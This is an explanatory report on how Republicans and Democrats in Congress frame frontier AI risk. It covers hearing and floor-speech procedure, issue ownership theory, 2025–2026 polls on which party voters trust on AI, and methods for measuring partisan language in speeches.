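# Partisan framing of frontier AI risk in the US Congress

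## How Congress debates AI and what it means to own an issue

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Members of the United States Congress discuss the dangers of these models in committee hearings, in House and Senate floor speeches, and through the bills and letters they sign. Partisan framing means that Republicans and Democrats describe the same subject in different terms. Whether the parties frame frontier AI differently, and whether the party that voters trust on the issue also raises it more often, are questions about speech in Congress, which follows rules that favour the majority party.

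### Hearings and floor speeches

At a hearing, a committee takes testimony from witnesses and questions them. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, sets the agenda, calls the hearing, selects the witnesses and decides the order in which they testify. The majority party therefore chooses whether a hearing on AI focuses on competition with China, chatbots that children use, or the loss of control over advanced systems.

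Under House Rule XI, minority members of a committee may call their own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing if a majority of them ask the chair before the hearing ends. They rarely invoke the rule formally, according to *House Committee Hearings* (2025), a guide from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. In most hearings the majority negotiates with the minority and invites some of its witnesses, so the minority needs the rule only if the majority refuses. Minority members did invoke it in 2005, over the renewal of the USA PATRIOT Act, and in 2017, over a bill on financial regulation. The chair still picks the date and place of the extra day, and the committee alone decides what testimony is pertinent. It need not permit questions outside the announced subject, so a member who wants to raise human extinction at a hearing on chip exports depends on the chair to allow it.

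*C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025), which presents a dataset of questions and answers from 16,130 hearings through 2022, describes the usual order of a hearing. After a roll call, the chair speaks, members and witnesses make statements, and then questioning alternates between the majority and minority. House members ordinarily get five minutes each, and many use that time for something other than asking questions. Rudra and colleagues point out that a member who demands of an official whether it isn't true that the agency failed to act is making an accusation phrased as a question. Such loaded questions are useful for studying framing because they show what the speaker takes the problem to be.

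A floor speech involves no witnesses, and nobody has to answer it. Much of what members say on the floor concerns the bill under debate, and the majority largely decides which bills come up. But both chambers also set aside time for remarks on any subject, such as the one-minute speeches in the House. Members of either party can use that time to bring up AI even when it isn't on the schedule.

This makes floor speeches the better guide to how often a party chooses to talk about AI. In a hearing, the minority is partly reacting to a topic the majority picked, so the number of its remarks is a weak measure of its priorities. But hearings make it easier to compare how the parties describe the danger, because members of both parties are responding to the same witnesses on the same day, while floor speeches may be given months apart.

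Floor debates and hearings also leave different written records. The Congressional Record, the official published account of floor proceedings, appears daily while Congress sits. Members can revise their remarks and add text they never spoke, so it is not a perfect transcript. Rudra and colleagues estimate that official hearing transcripts take between two months and two years to appear, and they found that the accompanying data sometimes omit members and witnesses who attended. Any word count of hearings held in 2026 therefore relies on an incomplete set of official transcripts or on unofficial ones.

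### Party control from 2023 to 2026

A Congress lasts two years, and the debate about frontier AI falls mostly within two of them.

| Congress | Period | House majority | Senate majority | President |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118th | January 2023 to January 2025 | Republican | Democratic | Joe Biden (Democrat) |
| 119th | January 2025 to January 2027 | Republican | Republican | Donald Trump (Republican) from 20 January 2025 |

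Republicans have chaired every House committee throughout this period. Senate chairs passed from Democrats to Republicans in January 2025, so any comparison of Senate hearings before and after that date also reflects a change in which party chose the topics. If Democratic senators spoke less about a danger in 2025 than in 2023, they may have lost interest or just been unable to call hearings about it.

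Independents are harder to classify by party. Senators Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Angus King of Maine belong to neither party but caucus with the Democrats, meaning that they organise with them and receive their committee seats through them. The Democratic Senate majority in the 118th Congress depended on independents. Rudra and colleagues label independents separately, so a question from Sanders does not count as Democratic in their data. A researcher could equally count him as a Democrat, because he works with them, or exclude him.

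Whether to count an independent as a Democrat hardly matters on taxes or immigration, because so many members speak about them, but it can decide the result on a rare topic. Suppose Democrats give ten speeches in a year that mention human extinction from AI, and one independent gives five more. Counting him as a Democrat raises the party's total by half. If a study reports only one of the two totals, readers can't see how much this choice affected the result.

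### Which dangers count

Frontier AI risk means severe harm from the most capable models: help with building biological or other weapons, large cyberattacks, or systems that escape human control. Existential risk is the part that involves human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. It is often discussed with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at most mental work, and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds them.

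Members of Congress also worry about AI harms that fall outside frontier AI risk, some of which are already happening. They worry about deepfakes, which are fabricated images, recordings or videos of real people. They also worry that chatbots may harm children who confide in them and that employers may replace workers with software. Making a deepfake does not require a frontier model. Job loss is closer to frontier risk, since more capable models could replace more people, but even widespread unemployment is not a weapon, an attack or a loss of control over AI. The distinction is about the type of harm and does not imply that either type deserves more attention.

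Speeches about China need the same care. A senator who warns that China will overtake the United States is describing the danger of losing a contest. The speech describes frontier AI risk only if the senator also says how the models could cause harm, for instance if a foreign army used them to attack power grids.

Without these separations a count of "AI risk" speeches would mislead, because a party can say a great deal about one harm and nothing about another. Two measures keep the matter straight. The attention share is the share of a party's speeches that mention AI. The risk share is the share of those AI speeches that describe frontier AI risk. Multiplied together, they give the share of all the party's speeches that describe frontier AI risk:

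attention share × risk share = frontier-risk speeches as a share of all speeches

Two parties can describe frontier AI risk in the same share of their speeches even if one talks about AI much more often and the other is much more likely to describe the risk when it does. For example, a party that mentions AI in 10% of its speeches and describes frontier AI risk in a tenth of those would describe it in 1% of all its speeches. So would a party that mentions AI in only 2% of its speeches but describes frontier AI risk in half of them.

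### Frames

Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, defined framing as picking out some aspects of a subject and making them stand out (quoted in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*). He says this selection promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally or how to treat it. Two speakers can therefore frame AI in opposite ways by choosing different facts, even if all of those facts are true.

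Sociologists who study protest movements distinguish three kinds of framing. Diagnostic framing names a problem and assigns blame, prognostic framing proposes a solution, and motivational framing calls people to act (Benford and Snow, 2000, *Framing Processes and Social Movements*). The distinction between diagnosis and solution is the useful one for speeches in Congress. "Response frame" is a plainer name for the solution part, since "prognostic" sounds like a forecast. Legislators praise technologies as well as fear them, so a diagnostic frame can also describe a technology's promise.

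Two invented senators show how this works for AI. The Republican's diagnosis is that China is close to winning the race for advanced AI and that a tangle of state rules is slowing American companies down. The response is preemption, a federal law that blocks states from making their own AI rules. The Democrat's diagnosis is that a few companies are releasing powerful models that no outsider has tested, and the response is a law that requires testing before release.

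Members can share a diagnosis and still prefer different remedies. A different Republican might agree with the Democrat's diagnosis, distrust large technology companies just as much, and still prefer lawsuits by injured citizens to a new federal agency. A different Democrat might accept the race with China and conclude that Washington should restrict chip exports. The Democrat who wants testing and the Republican who wants lawsuits fear the same thing, but they would vote differently on a bill to create a testing agency. A method that only counts alarmed words would record them as agreeing, while their votes alone would not show the shared fear.

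### Valence issues and position issues

In *Spatial Models of Party Competition*, Stokes (1963) argued that a model of politics popularised by the economist Anthony Downs fitted poorly with how electorates behave. In that model, voters and parties occupy points on a line, for example from less government intervention to more, and parties move along the line to win votes. Stokes used the term position issues for questions on which voters want different things, such as prohibition and civil liberties. On what he called valence issues, nearly everyone wants the same thing and voters judge which party will deliver it. Corruption is the standard example of a valence issue. No party campaigns in favour of it, so parties argue over which is cleaner and which is to blame.

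Frontier AI risk looks like a valence issue in terms of goals, since no candidate supports AI-designed pathogens, but it becomes a position issue once members debate the means, such as whether companies should need a licence or whether states may regulate. Unlike with corruption, members can also disagree about whether the danger is real or near, and a member who thinks the talk of extinction is science fiction is not competing to be the best at preventing it. The parties could therefore differ over the goal of policy, the tools or the facts, and each kind of difference would show up in different words.

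### Issue ownership

The idea that parties own issues comes mainly from Petrocik (1996), *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*. A party owns an issue when voters believe it handles the issue better than its opponent. Handling an issue well, in this sense, takes more than technical skill. The passages of Petrocik quoted in *What Are the Sources of Political Parties' Issue Ownership?* (Stubager and Slothuus, 2012) describe a reputation that a party earns through a history of attention and initiative, until voters think it more sincere about the problem. American political scientists have usually said that Republicans own crime, taxes and the military, and that Democrats own health care, education and the welfare state.

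According to the theory, voters choose partly by the problems on their minds, and campaigns can influence which problems those are. A candidate should therefore talk about the issues on which the party has the better reputation and keep quiet about the rest. Petrocik examined news reports and the problems voters named as important in the presidential elections from 1960 to 1992, and found that candidates did stress different problems and that results followed voters' concerns.

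A party can come to own an issue in two ways, one much weaker than the other. The weaker is what Petrocik called a "lease", a short-term advantage that one party gains when something goes wrong while the other governs. The stronger lasts longer and grows out of a party's ties to particular social groups, such as the poor or the well-off. Frontier AI is too new for either party to have a long record on it, so any advantage is more likely to be a lease or to carry over from a related issue. Republicans may benefit from their old reputation on military matters if voters think of AI as a military issue, while Democrats may benefit from their reputation for helping people who need public support if voters think of AI as a threat to those people. If this conjecture is right, framing comes before ownership, because a party that persuades voters what kind of issue AI is would also settle which party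 owns it.

The usual way to find out which party owns an issue such as AI is to ask voters which party is better on it. Stubager and Slothuus tested what shapes such answers with a survey of 4,018 Danish voters after the 2007 election. Party loyalty, personal attitudes, judgments of performance, and links between parties and social groups all had independent effects, but loyalty had the largest effect on most issues. The sizes of these effects may differ in the United States, which has two parties rather than Denmark's many. Still, when Democrats tell a pollster that they trust Democrats on AI, much of the answer may have nothing to do with AI.

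Green and Jennings, in *Party Reputations and Policy Priorities*, cite work by the political scientist Patrick Egan, who found that voters associate a party with caring about the issues it owns but do not necessarily prefer its policies on them.

Petrocik's theory concerns campaigns, but Green and Jennings extended it to politicians in office by studying laws and leaders' annual speeches in the United States from 1947 to 2012 and in Britain from 1950 to 2010. A party's reputation helped to predict the agenda, most clearly in the State of the Union address. The effect weakened when other problems became prominent in the public's mind, and it was also weaker under divided government, when different parties hold the presidency and Congress. If that pattern holds, ownership should have been less visible in 2023 and 2024, when a Republican House faced a Democratic president, than in 2025 and 2026.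 However, laws and presidential addresses are collective products, and an ordinary member with a free minute on the floor is under fewer constraints.

### When parties talk about each other's issues

Other research gives ownership a much smaller role. *The Origins of Campaign Agendas* (Sides, 2006) found a weak effect in candidates' advertisements from the 1998 House and Senate campaigns. Candidates were quite willing to "trespass" on the other party's issues, and they did so more easily when they framed those issues in certain ways. A later article, *The Consequences of Campaign Agendas* (Sides, 2007), explained that, in theory, candidates should stress both the issues their party owns and the issues the public cares about, but these can conflict. A Republican with a poor reputation on AI could escape the conflict by discussing AI as a question of national strength.

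Members also have personal reasons to take up issues their party doesn't own. In *Issue Politics in Congress*, Sulkin (2005) reports that winners regularly take up the priority issues of the challengers they have just beaten, a habit she named issue uptake. In *Uptake and Public Policy*, Sulkin (2010) reports that uptake appears in the bills they introduce and cosponsor and in their floor statements. Her evidence concerns individual legislators addressing their own electoral weaknesses, and it does not show whole parties responding to a salient issue. It is still a reason for caution about ownership, because a legislator may talk about a subject precisely because someone else was seen as stronger on it.

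### Disagreement without ideology

In *Beyond Ideology*, the political scientist Frances Lee (2009) argued that competition for power also divides the parties, in addition to their reputations and voters. Democrats and Republicans in the Senate, she argued, fight over many issues that do not divide liberals from conservatives. One reason is that a president's success reflects on his party, so when he takes up an issue, senators have a reason to support or oppose him regardless of their views on it.

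*Insecure Majorities* (Lee, 2016) attributes partisan conflict to competition for control of Congress. For decades after 1932, Democrats looked like a permanent majority, and neither party had much reason to invest in attacking the other. Since 1980, control has changed hands often and margins have been thin, so each party must keep telling voters why they should prefer it, which leads it to magnify differences. Charges of failure or incompetence work at least as well as ideological ones, since they can also reach swing voters. Lee used testimony from members and staff to show that parties focus more on passing laws when they have more power and more on messaging when they have less.

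She acknowledged that nobody can observe a member's motives directly, and that the standard measures of ideology, which rely on votes, cannot distinguish principled disagreement from strategic disagreement. The same problem arises with AI. A Democrat who calls a Republican president's AI policy reckless may be alarmed, campaigning, or both.

### Three predictions

These arguments lead to three different expectations about what members of Congress say.

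Under issue ownership theory, the party with the better reputation on AI should have the higher attention share. Since reputations are supposed to last, that party should keep its lead after a change of government. If polls show no clear owner, the theory makes no prediction, and any observed gap between the parties would need another explanation.

The shared-issue prediction is that both parties talk about AI at similar rates once the public cares about it, but frame it differently. As AI becomes more prominent, the parties' attention shares should rise together, while their diagnoses and responses remain different. A large, lasting gap in attention would count against this prediction, as would a finding that the parties use much the same words.

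The out-party prediction, which follows from Lee, is that the party out of power warns more about risk and so has the higher risk share. Republicans should have been more alarmed under Biden, and Democrats more alarmed once Trump took office in January 2025. This is a rough test because the switch happened only once, and Republicans were only partly out of power in 2023, when they already held the House. AI also changed enormously in the same years, which could raise the risk share of both parties, so the test depends on whether the gap between them changed direction. Lee's argument also implies only that the out party will attack, and it could complain about too much regulation as easily as it could warn about dangerous models.

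If voters turn out to trust Democrats more on AI, either issue ownership or lack of power could explain a high count of Democratic warnings in 2025 and 2026. Only the record of 2023 and 2024, when a Democrat was president, could help separate the two explanations.

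## Which party voters trust on AI

Issue ownership theory can predict which party will talk more about AI only if voters think one party handles it better. At least eight national polls between December 2025 and October 2026 asked Americans to choose between the parties on AI. Most found no clear leader, and how many people picked a party depended heavily on whether the pollster let them say "neither".

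### Polls that let people reject both parties

In December 2025, 23% of registered voters trusted Democrats to handle AI and 25% trusted Republicans, according to Cousens, Smith and Russell (2025), in *Views of AI and data centers*, a report from the polling project Navigator Research. The rest trusted neither party or did not know. An NBC News poll in early March 2026 had similar results. According to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026), 20% thought Republicans were better at handling AI and 19% thought Democrats were, while 33% said neither party was doing a good job and 24% said the two were about the same. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster whose firm helped conduct the survey, called the issue "up for grabs".

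Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026) asked 3,554 adults a slightly different question: which party they agreed with on each of a dozen policy areas. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Appendix* that 23% agreed with Republicans on AI, 22% with Democrats and 51% with neither. The issue with the next highest share agreeing with neither party was the budget deficit, at 33%.

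The same data include examples of issue ownership. Democrats led by 14 points on health care and have led in every Pew reading on it since 2016. Republicans led by 14 points on crime and have led in every reading since 2022. There is only one reading on AI, and it is a tie.

In the most recent of these polls, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on AI and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Even among people who identify with a party, only about half said their own party was better equipped to handle the issue.

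### Polls that push for a choice

Party loyalty matters more when a poll presses people to choose. In April 2026, Fox News (2026) found that 51% chose Democrats on AI and 46% chose Republicans, which left almost nobody undecided. Among Republicans, 84% chose their own party. This fits the Danish finding about party loyalty.

Fox described the 5-point gap as no clear advantage. In a sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error is about 3 points for each party's share but about 6 points for the gap between them. The margin doubles because, when nearly everyone picks one of two parties, a point lost by one is usually gained by the other.

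In September the polls began to conflict. A New York Times/Siena poll put Republicans ahead by 42% to 40%, again within the margin of error. AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led, according to Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026). They led by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 but trailed by 32 among those under 30. A few days later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats among 1,074 likely voters, though its free summary doesn't give the size of the lead. Then Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%, a lead too large to be sampling error in an ordinary national poll.

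| Poll | Date | Sample | Democrats | Republicans | Picked neither party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | 4–8 December 2025 | 1,000 registered voters | 23% | 25% | 52% |
| NBC News | 27 February–3 March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | 19% | 20% | 57% |
| Fox News | 17–20 April 2026 | 1,001 registered voters | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| Pew Research Center | 6–12 July 2026 | 3,554 adults | 22% | 23% | 51% |
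| New York Times/Siena | released 15 September 2026 | voters | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | released 29 September 2026 | registered voters | 42% | 29% | 29% |

The Democratic share is almost the same in the two September polls in the table, but far fewer people chose Republicans in the second. Some voters may have turned against Republicans during two weeks of alarming news about AI, or the two pollsters may have treated hesitant respondents differently, and the totals alone aren't enough to tell which.

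The Democrats' 13-point lead on AI in the Quinnipiac poll may also have little to do with AI. They led on all seven issues in the poll, including immigration, and voters preferred them to Republicans to win the House by a similar margin, 51% to 39%.

After Democrats won the November midterms, the advocacy group Climate Power claimed a larger advantage for them. It said that a Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power has a stake in the result, and the result concerns only data centres. People mostly oppose these because of water, noise and electricity bills, so voters could trust a party on data centres even if it had no reputation on dangerous models.

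Neither party therefore has settled ownership of AI as an issue. The Democratic lead of late 2026 may grow into a lasting reputation, but so far it looks more like what Petrocik called a lease, a temporary advantage, because it appeared while 67% of adults disapproved of a Republican president's handling of AI. Issue ownership theory does not predict which party should have talked more about AI in speeches from 2025 and most of 2026.

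### How worried each party's voters are

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. In 2023, about 59% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, compared with 46% of Democrats. By June 2025 the figures were 50% and 51%, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), which draws on a survey of 5,023 adults.

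Democrats and Republicans were about equally concerned about AI in 2025, but Democrats' concern had been rising and Republicans' falling, and later polls suggest that both trends continued. In the NBC News poll of March 2026, 56% of Democrats viewed AI negatively, compared with 33% of Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. These questions differ from Pew's, so the results don't extend its trend line, but Democrats were more wary of AI in both polls. Attitudes to AI companies have diverged too. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

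Belief in existential risk may have followed a similar path. In July 2023, three in four Democrats and the same share of Republicans said AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). In an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans rated the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI as high, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The lower numbers don't show that fear has declined, because it is much easier to agree that something could happen eventually than to call it a high risk. The 16-point gap between the parties is better evidence of a change, since the 2023 poll found no gap, but the different wording could account for part of that too.

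Democratic and Republican voters are closer on more concrete dangers. In the same 2026 poll, majorities in each party saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults, including most people in both parties, called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The parties were much further apart on inequality, with 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans seeing a high risk that AI would increase it.

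### Where voters agree on regulation

Democrats and Republicans differ less in their support for regulation than in their fear of AI. In the Navigator survey, 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans wanted more regulation. The AI Policy Institute, which favours a cautious approach to AI, asked about a formal government review of the most advanced models before their wide release. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported the idea. A university survey from early 2026, with no advocacy group behind it, also found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026).

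Preemption of state AI rules is the clearest case of voters being less divided than their representatives. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports that Republicans tried to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a large budget law in 2025, and that a Republican representative later introduced a bill for a temporary one. Yet when Demand Progress (2025), a group that opposes such bans, asked likely voters about a bill of this kind, Republicans opposed it by 47% to 41% and Democrats by 57% to 30%. Republican members of Congress were not united either, since the ban failed in a Senate their party controlled.

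Voters disagree more about competition with China and about whether to trust the government. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans thought it important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, compared with 34% of Democrats. That gives Republican members a reason to use the China-race frame, which describes AI as a contest America must win. But the frame has limits even with their own voters. Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence* reports that 8 in 10 people, including majorities of both parties, chose developing AI carefully over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

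Fox News found in June 2025 that 52% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats were confident that the government could regulate AI properly. Some of that gap probably reflects opinions of Donald Trump, who was president at the time. A Democrat could want strict rules while doubting that his administration would write good ones.

### Whether voters follow their leaders

If voters take their views on AI from their party's leaders, polls partly reflect what politicians have already said. A researcher could test this by describing one policy, such as mandatory testing of frontier models, to everyone in a survey and telling a random half that Trump supports it. The difference in support between the two halves would be the effect of his endorsement. The closest available evidence does not fully match this design.

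When Demand Progress polled people on the bill to block state AI laws, 30% of Democrats supported it and 57% opposed it. Demand Progress then told Democrats that Trump and some Republicans in Congress were the bill's main sponsors, and asked whether Democratic leaders should support it. On this question, support was 14% and opposition 71%. Trump's name may well have caused the shift, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because the second question asked what party leaders should do, and the same people had already answered the first.

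*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment on a related subject. It gave some respondents information about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others information about deceptive uses by Republican candidates. The survey also asked whether the development of powerful AI should stop immediately for the time being. In a group of 1,477 people who on average liked Republicans far more than Democrats, about 41% said yes, although the stories about deception may have raised that figure. Because the party labels identify who misused AI in a campaign, the experiment can show how people react to misconduct by their own side or the other, but not how voters respond when a leader endorses a safety law.

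The best evidence over time comes from *Support for AI Development* (2024), which uses daily surveys. Average support for developing AI was higher among Republicans than among Democrats from December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. The paper suggests that people may support a powerful technology more when their own party holds power. Pew's figures fit this explanation, since Republican concern fell and Democratic concern rose between 2023 and 2025. But they also fit several others, including technology companies' new closeness to Trump. Power changed hands only once in this period, so the timing can't show which explanation is right.

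Trump's strongest supporters seem less willing to follow his lead on AI when it would affect their own neighbourhood. A CNBC poll, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), found that nearly 55% of people who identify with his MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. Yet only 29% would support a data centre within 10 miles of their home and 40% would oppose one, even though Trump was promoting data centres.

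### From polls to speeches

Voters can also influence politicians. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that many Republican candidates distanced themselves from unrestricted data centre construction as the midterms approached. In an August survey it describes, 52% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats opposed data centres in their communities. Those candidates had good reason to listen to local opinion, even when the president disagreed with it.

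A national poll can't show how often this happens in Congress, because each member answers to a single state or district and may care most about the people who vote in their primaries. Voters can also have an opinion on AI without wanting to hear about it. In July 2026, Pew Research Center asked about half its sample to name, in their own words, the issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss. Only 2% named technology or AI, while 27% named the economy. A member who ignored AI that summer could have been following public priorities closely, even though most voters wanted more regulation.

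Polls also don't measure how politicians describe AI risk. Republican voters' support for reviewing advanced models gives a Republican senator some freedom to speak about the danger, but the senator might present it as a threat from China or an abuse by large technology companies, or might not mention it at all.

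## What counts of speeches and hearing questions show

Researchers study how the parties themselves talk by counting phrases in the Congressional Record and in hearing transcripts. They have done this for floor speeches dating back to 1873, for two decades of hearing questions, and for debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for frontier AI risk in Congress, so most of the evidence comes from these related studies.

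### Guessing a speaker's party from one phrase

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) present a widely used measure of partisan language in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*. They imagine an observer who knows how often each party uses every phrase but doesn't know who is speaking. The observer starts by giving each party a 50% chance, hears one phrase, and revises the odds. Partisanship is the average probability the observer then assigns to the speaker's true party. It is 0.5 if the parties talk identically and 1 if they have no phrases in common.

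To write this as a formula, let R(j) be the share of everything Republicans say that consists of phrase j, and let D(j) be the same share for Democrats. After hearing phrase j, the observer gives this probability to the speaker being a Republican:

ρ(j) = R(j) ÷ [R(j) + D(j)]

Partisanship averages the observer's confidence in the right answer over both parties and all phrases, where Σ means "add up over every phrase":

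partisanship = ½ × Σ R(j) × ρ(j) + ½ × Σ D(j) × [1 − ρ(j)]

Suppose members of Congress only said two phrases. Republicans say "AI race" 60% of the time and "guardrails" 40% of the time, and Democrats do the reverse. An observer who hears "AI race" thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the speaker is a Republican, and one who hears "guardrails" thinks the probability is 0.4. If the speaker is a Republican, the observer's average confidence in the right answer is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The average is the same for a Democrat, so partisanship is 0.52.

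That measure is below 60% for a 60–40 split because it averages the observer's confidence in the speaker's true party, which is 0.6 when the speaker belongs to the likelier party and 0.4 otherwise. An observer who had to bet on one party would always pick the likelier one and would be right 60% of the time.

Small differences add up over a whole speech. An average minute of speech in Congress contains about 33 phrases after Gentzkow and colleagues remove very common words and procedural language. If a member in the invented example drew 33 phrases independently, the observer's average confidence in the true party would rise from 0.52 to about 0.82. Real speakers repeat themselves and stick to a subject, so the evidence would build up more slowly.

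### Why rare phrases mislead

The formula needs the true rate at which each party uses each phrase, but researchers have only the speeches members happened to give. In an extreme case, one Republican and one Democrat each say a single phrase, picked at random from the same two. Half the time they pick different phrases, and the formula gives 1, as though the parties had no phrases in common. The rest of the time they pick the same phrase, and it gives 0.5. The average is 0.75, even though party had no effect on what either said. With a thousand phrases, the average would be above 0.99.

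Gentzkow and colleagues worked with 508,352 different two-word phrases, so this bias was a serious problem. When they assigned speakers to parties at random, partisanship should have been 0.5, but the uncorrected formula gave results far from it. For the real parties, the uncorrected figures implied that language had been much more partisan in the past than it is today. Excluding rare phrases didn't solve the problem, since some bias remained even after they dropped 99% of phrases.

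They used two corrections. The simpler one scores each speaker's phrases by how everyone else uses them. If one Republican says "recursive self-improvement" 30 times and nobody else says it, the uncorrected formula treats the phrase as a perfect sign of a Republican. The corrected formula drops it, because nobody else's speech shows which party it belongs to. The other correction, which they prefer, is a statistical penalty that pulls the estimated effect of party on each phrase towards zero unless the data clearly support an effect. This version also accounts for a speaker's state, region, chamber, gender and majority status, so a regional expression doesn't count as Republican just because many Republicans come from that region. Both corrections gave results close to 0.5 on the shuffled data.

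Any study of frontier AI risk would need a correction of this kind, because the vocabulary is new and few members use it. A raw list of "Republican" and "Democratic" phrases about superintelligence might mostly reflect which members happened to mention it.

### Party language since 1873

After correcting for the bias, Gentzkow and colleagues find that the gap between the parties' language changed little for more than a century and then widened quickly. An observer who heard a one-minute speech would have assigned a probability of 54% to the speaker's true party in 1873–75, 57% in 1989–90 and 73% in 2007–09. They date the sharp rise to the congressional election of 1994, when Republicans took control of Congress with a shared platform and help from consultants who tested which words persuaded voters. They think innovation in political persuasion was a likely cause, but they do not claim to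 have proved it.

Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün (2022), in *Gaining Insights on U.S. Senate Speeches*, found a similar pattern with a different method. Their model estimates the main dimension on which senators' language differs within each topic, without using party labels. In 614,613 Senate speeches from 1981 to 2017, that dimension hardly separated the parties before the 1990s. The gap then widened rapidly, peaked around 2010 and narrowed slightly afterwards. They used the speech data that Gentzkow and colleagues had compiled, so their result supports the earlier method, but any faults in the data could affect both studies.

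Gentzkow and colleagues also separated how often each party discusses a subject from the words it uses to discuss it. They sorted phrases into 22 topics and measured how well an observer could guess a speaker's party from the topic alone, and then from the phrases chosen within a topic. Word choice within topics revealed much more about party and accounted for most of the rise since the 1990s. For example, Republicans say "death tax" and Democrats say "estate tax" when referring to the same tax.

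They found no strong general link between how much members discussed a topic and how partisan their language about it was. During the world wars, members talked far more about defence, but the parties' language on it did not diverge. AI could likewise become a much more common subject in Congress without becoming more partisan, or the parties' language could diverge while few members talk about it.

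The data stop in 2016, before members had much to say about frontier AI, and researchers cannot safely apply the partisan phrases from those years to new material. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) describes a model built on the 1,000 most partisan phrases in congressional speech from 2015 and 2016. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real values for other congressional speech, where 1 would be a perfect match, but at only 0.23 for television news segments that people had rated by hand. Speeches about AI are closer to other speeches than television is, but a list of phrases about taxes and immigration would still be of little use for measuring their partisanship. A better list would come from AI speeches themselves.

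### How one member can change the result

The attention share and the risk share are simpler to calculate than partisanship, but a few speakers can distort them too. In an invented example, Democrats give 10,000 speeches; 200 mention AI, and 60 of those describe frontier AI risk. Republicans give 8,000 speeches; 160 mention AI, and 24 of those describe the risk. Both parties have an attention share of 2%, but Democrats appear twice as likely to describe the risk when they mention AI.

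Suppose one Democrat gave 40 of the 60 risk speeches and no other speeches. Without that member, the Democratic risk share falls below the Republican share.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats without one member |
|---|---|---|---|
| All speeches | 10,000 | 8,000 | 9,960 |
| Speeches that mention AI | 200 | 160 | 160 |
| AI speeches that describe frontier AI risk | 60 | 24 | 20 |
| Attention share | 2% | 2% | 1.6% |
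| Risk share | 30% | 15% | 12.5% |

Both Democratic risk shares are correct. Across the whole debate, 30% of Democrats' AI speeches mention frontier AI risk, but the 12.5% figure is more useful for predicting what another Democrat would say.

Forty speeches by one person mostly show what that person thinks, but an ordinary significance test would treat every speech as independent evidence. The margin of error on the gap between 30% and 15% would then be about 8 points, so the gap would look statistically significant. Counting members as well as speeches helps. If each of the other risk speeches came from a different member, then 21 Democrats and 24 Republicans had raised the danger at least once.

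Excluding independents can have the same effect as removing a member. Gentzkow and colleagues leave out everyone who is neither a Republican nor a Democrat. Under that rule, Bernie Sanders's speech on AI, which he began on 25 February 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026), would not count for either party.

### AI and work in 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, measured attention and framing separately for one part of the AI debate, the effects of AI on work. They collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. For parliaments with two chambers, they used floor debates in the lower house, so their American data cover the House floor but not the Senate or any committee hearings. The article opens with a report by Senator Sanders on job losses from AI, but his own speeches are not in the data.

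The researchers first used dictionaries in several languages to find 19,411 speeches that mentioned AI, automation or related technologies. They then used Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to select the 5,317 that connected the technology to work, either directly or through broader subjects such as productivity. They kept the dictionary search broad because the model could discard irrelevant speeches but could not recover any that the dictionaries had missed.

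The model also labelled the frames in each speech. A diagnosis could be a threat, such as job losses or closer surveillance of workers, or an opportunity, such as higher productivity. There were four kinds of response:

- regulation and restriction, which includes worker protections and bans;
- enablement and investment, which includes help for firms that adopt AI;
- training;
- compensation, such as unemployment insurance or a basic income.

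Each speech could receive up to two diagnoses and two responses. The model's input included the original text but not the speaker's party family or government status.

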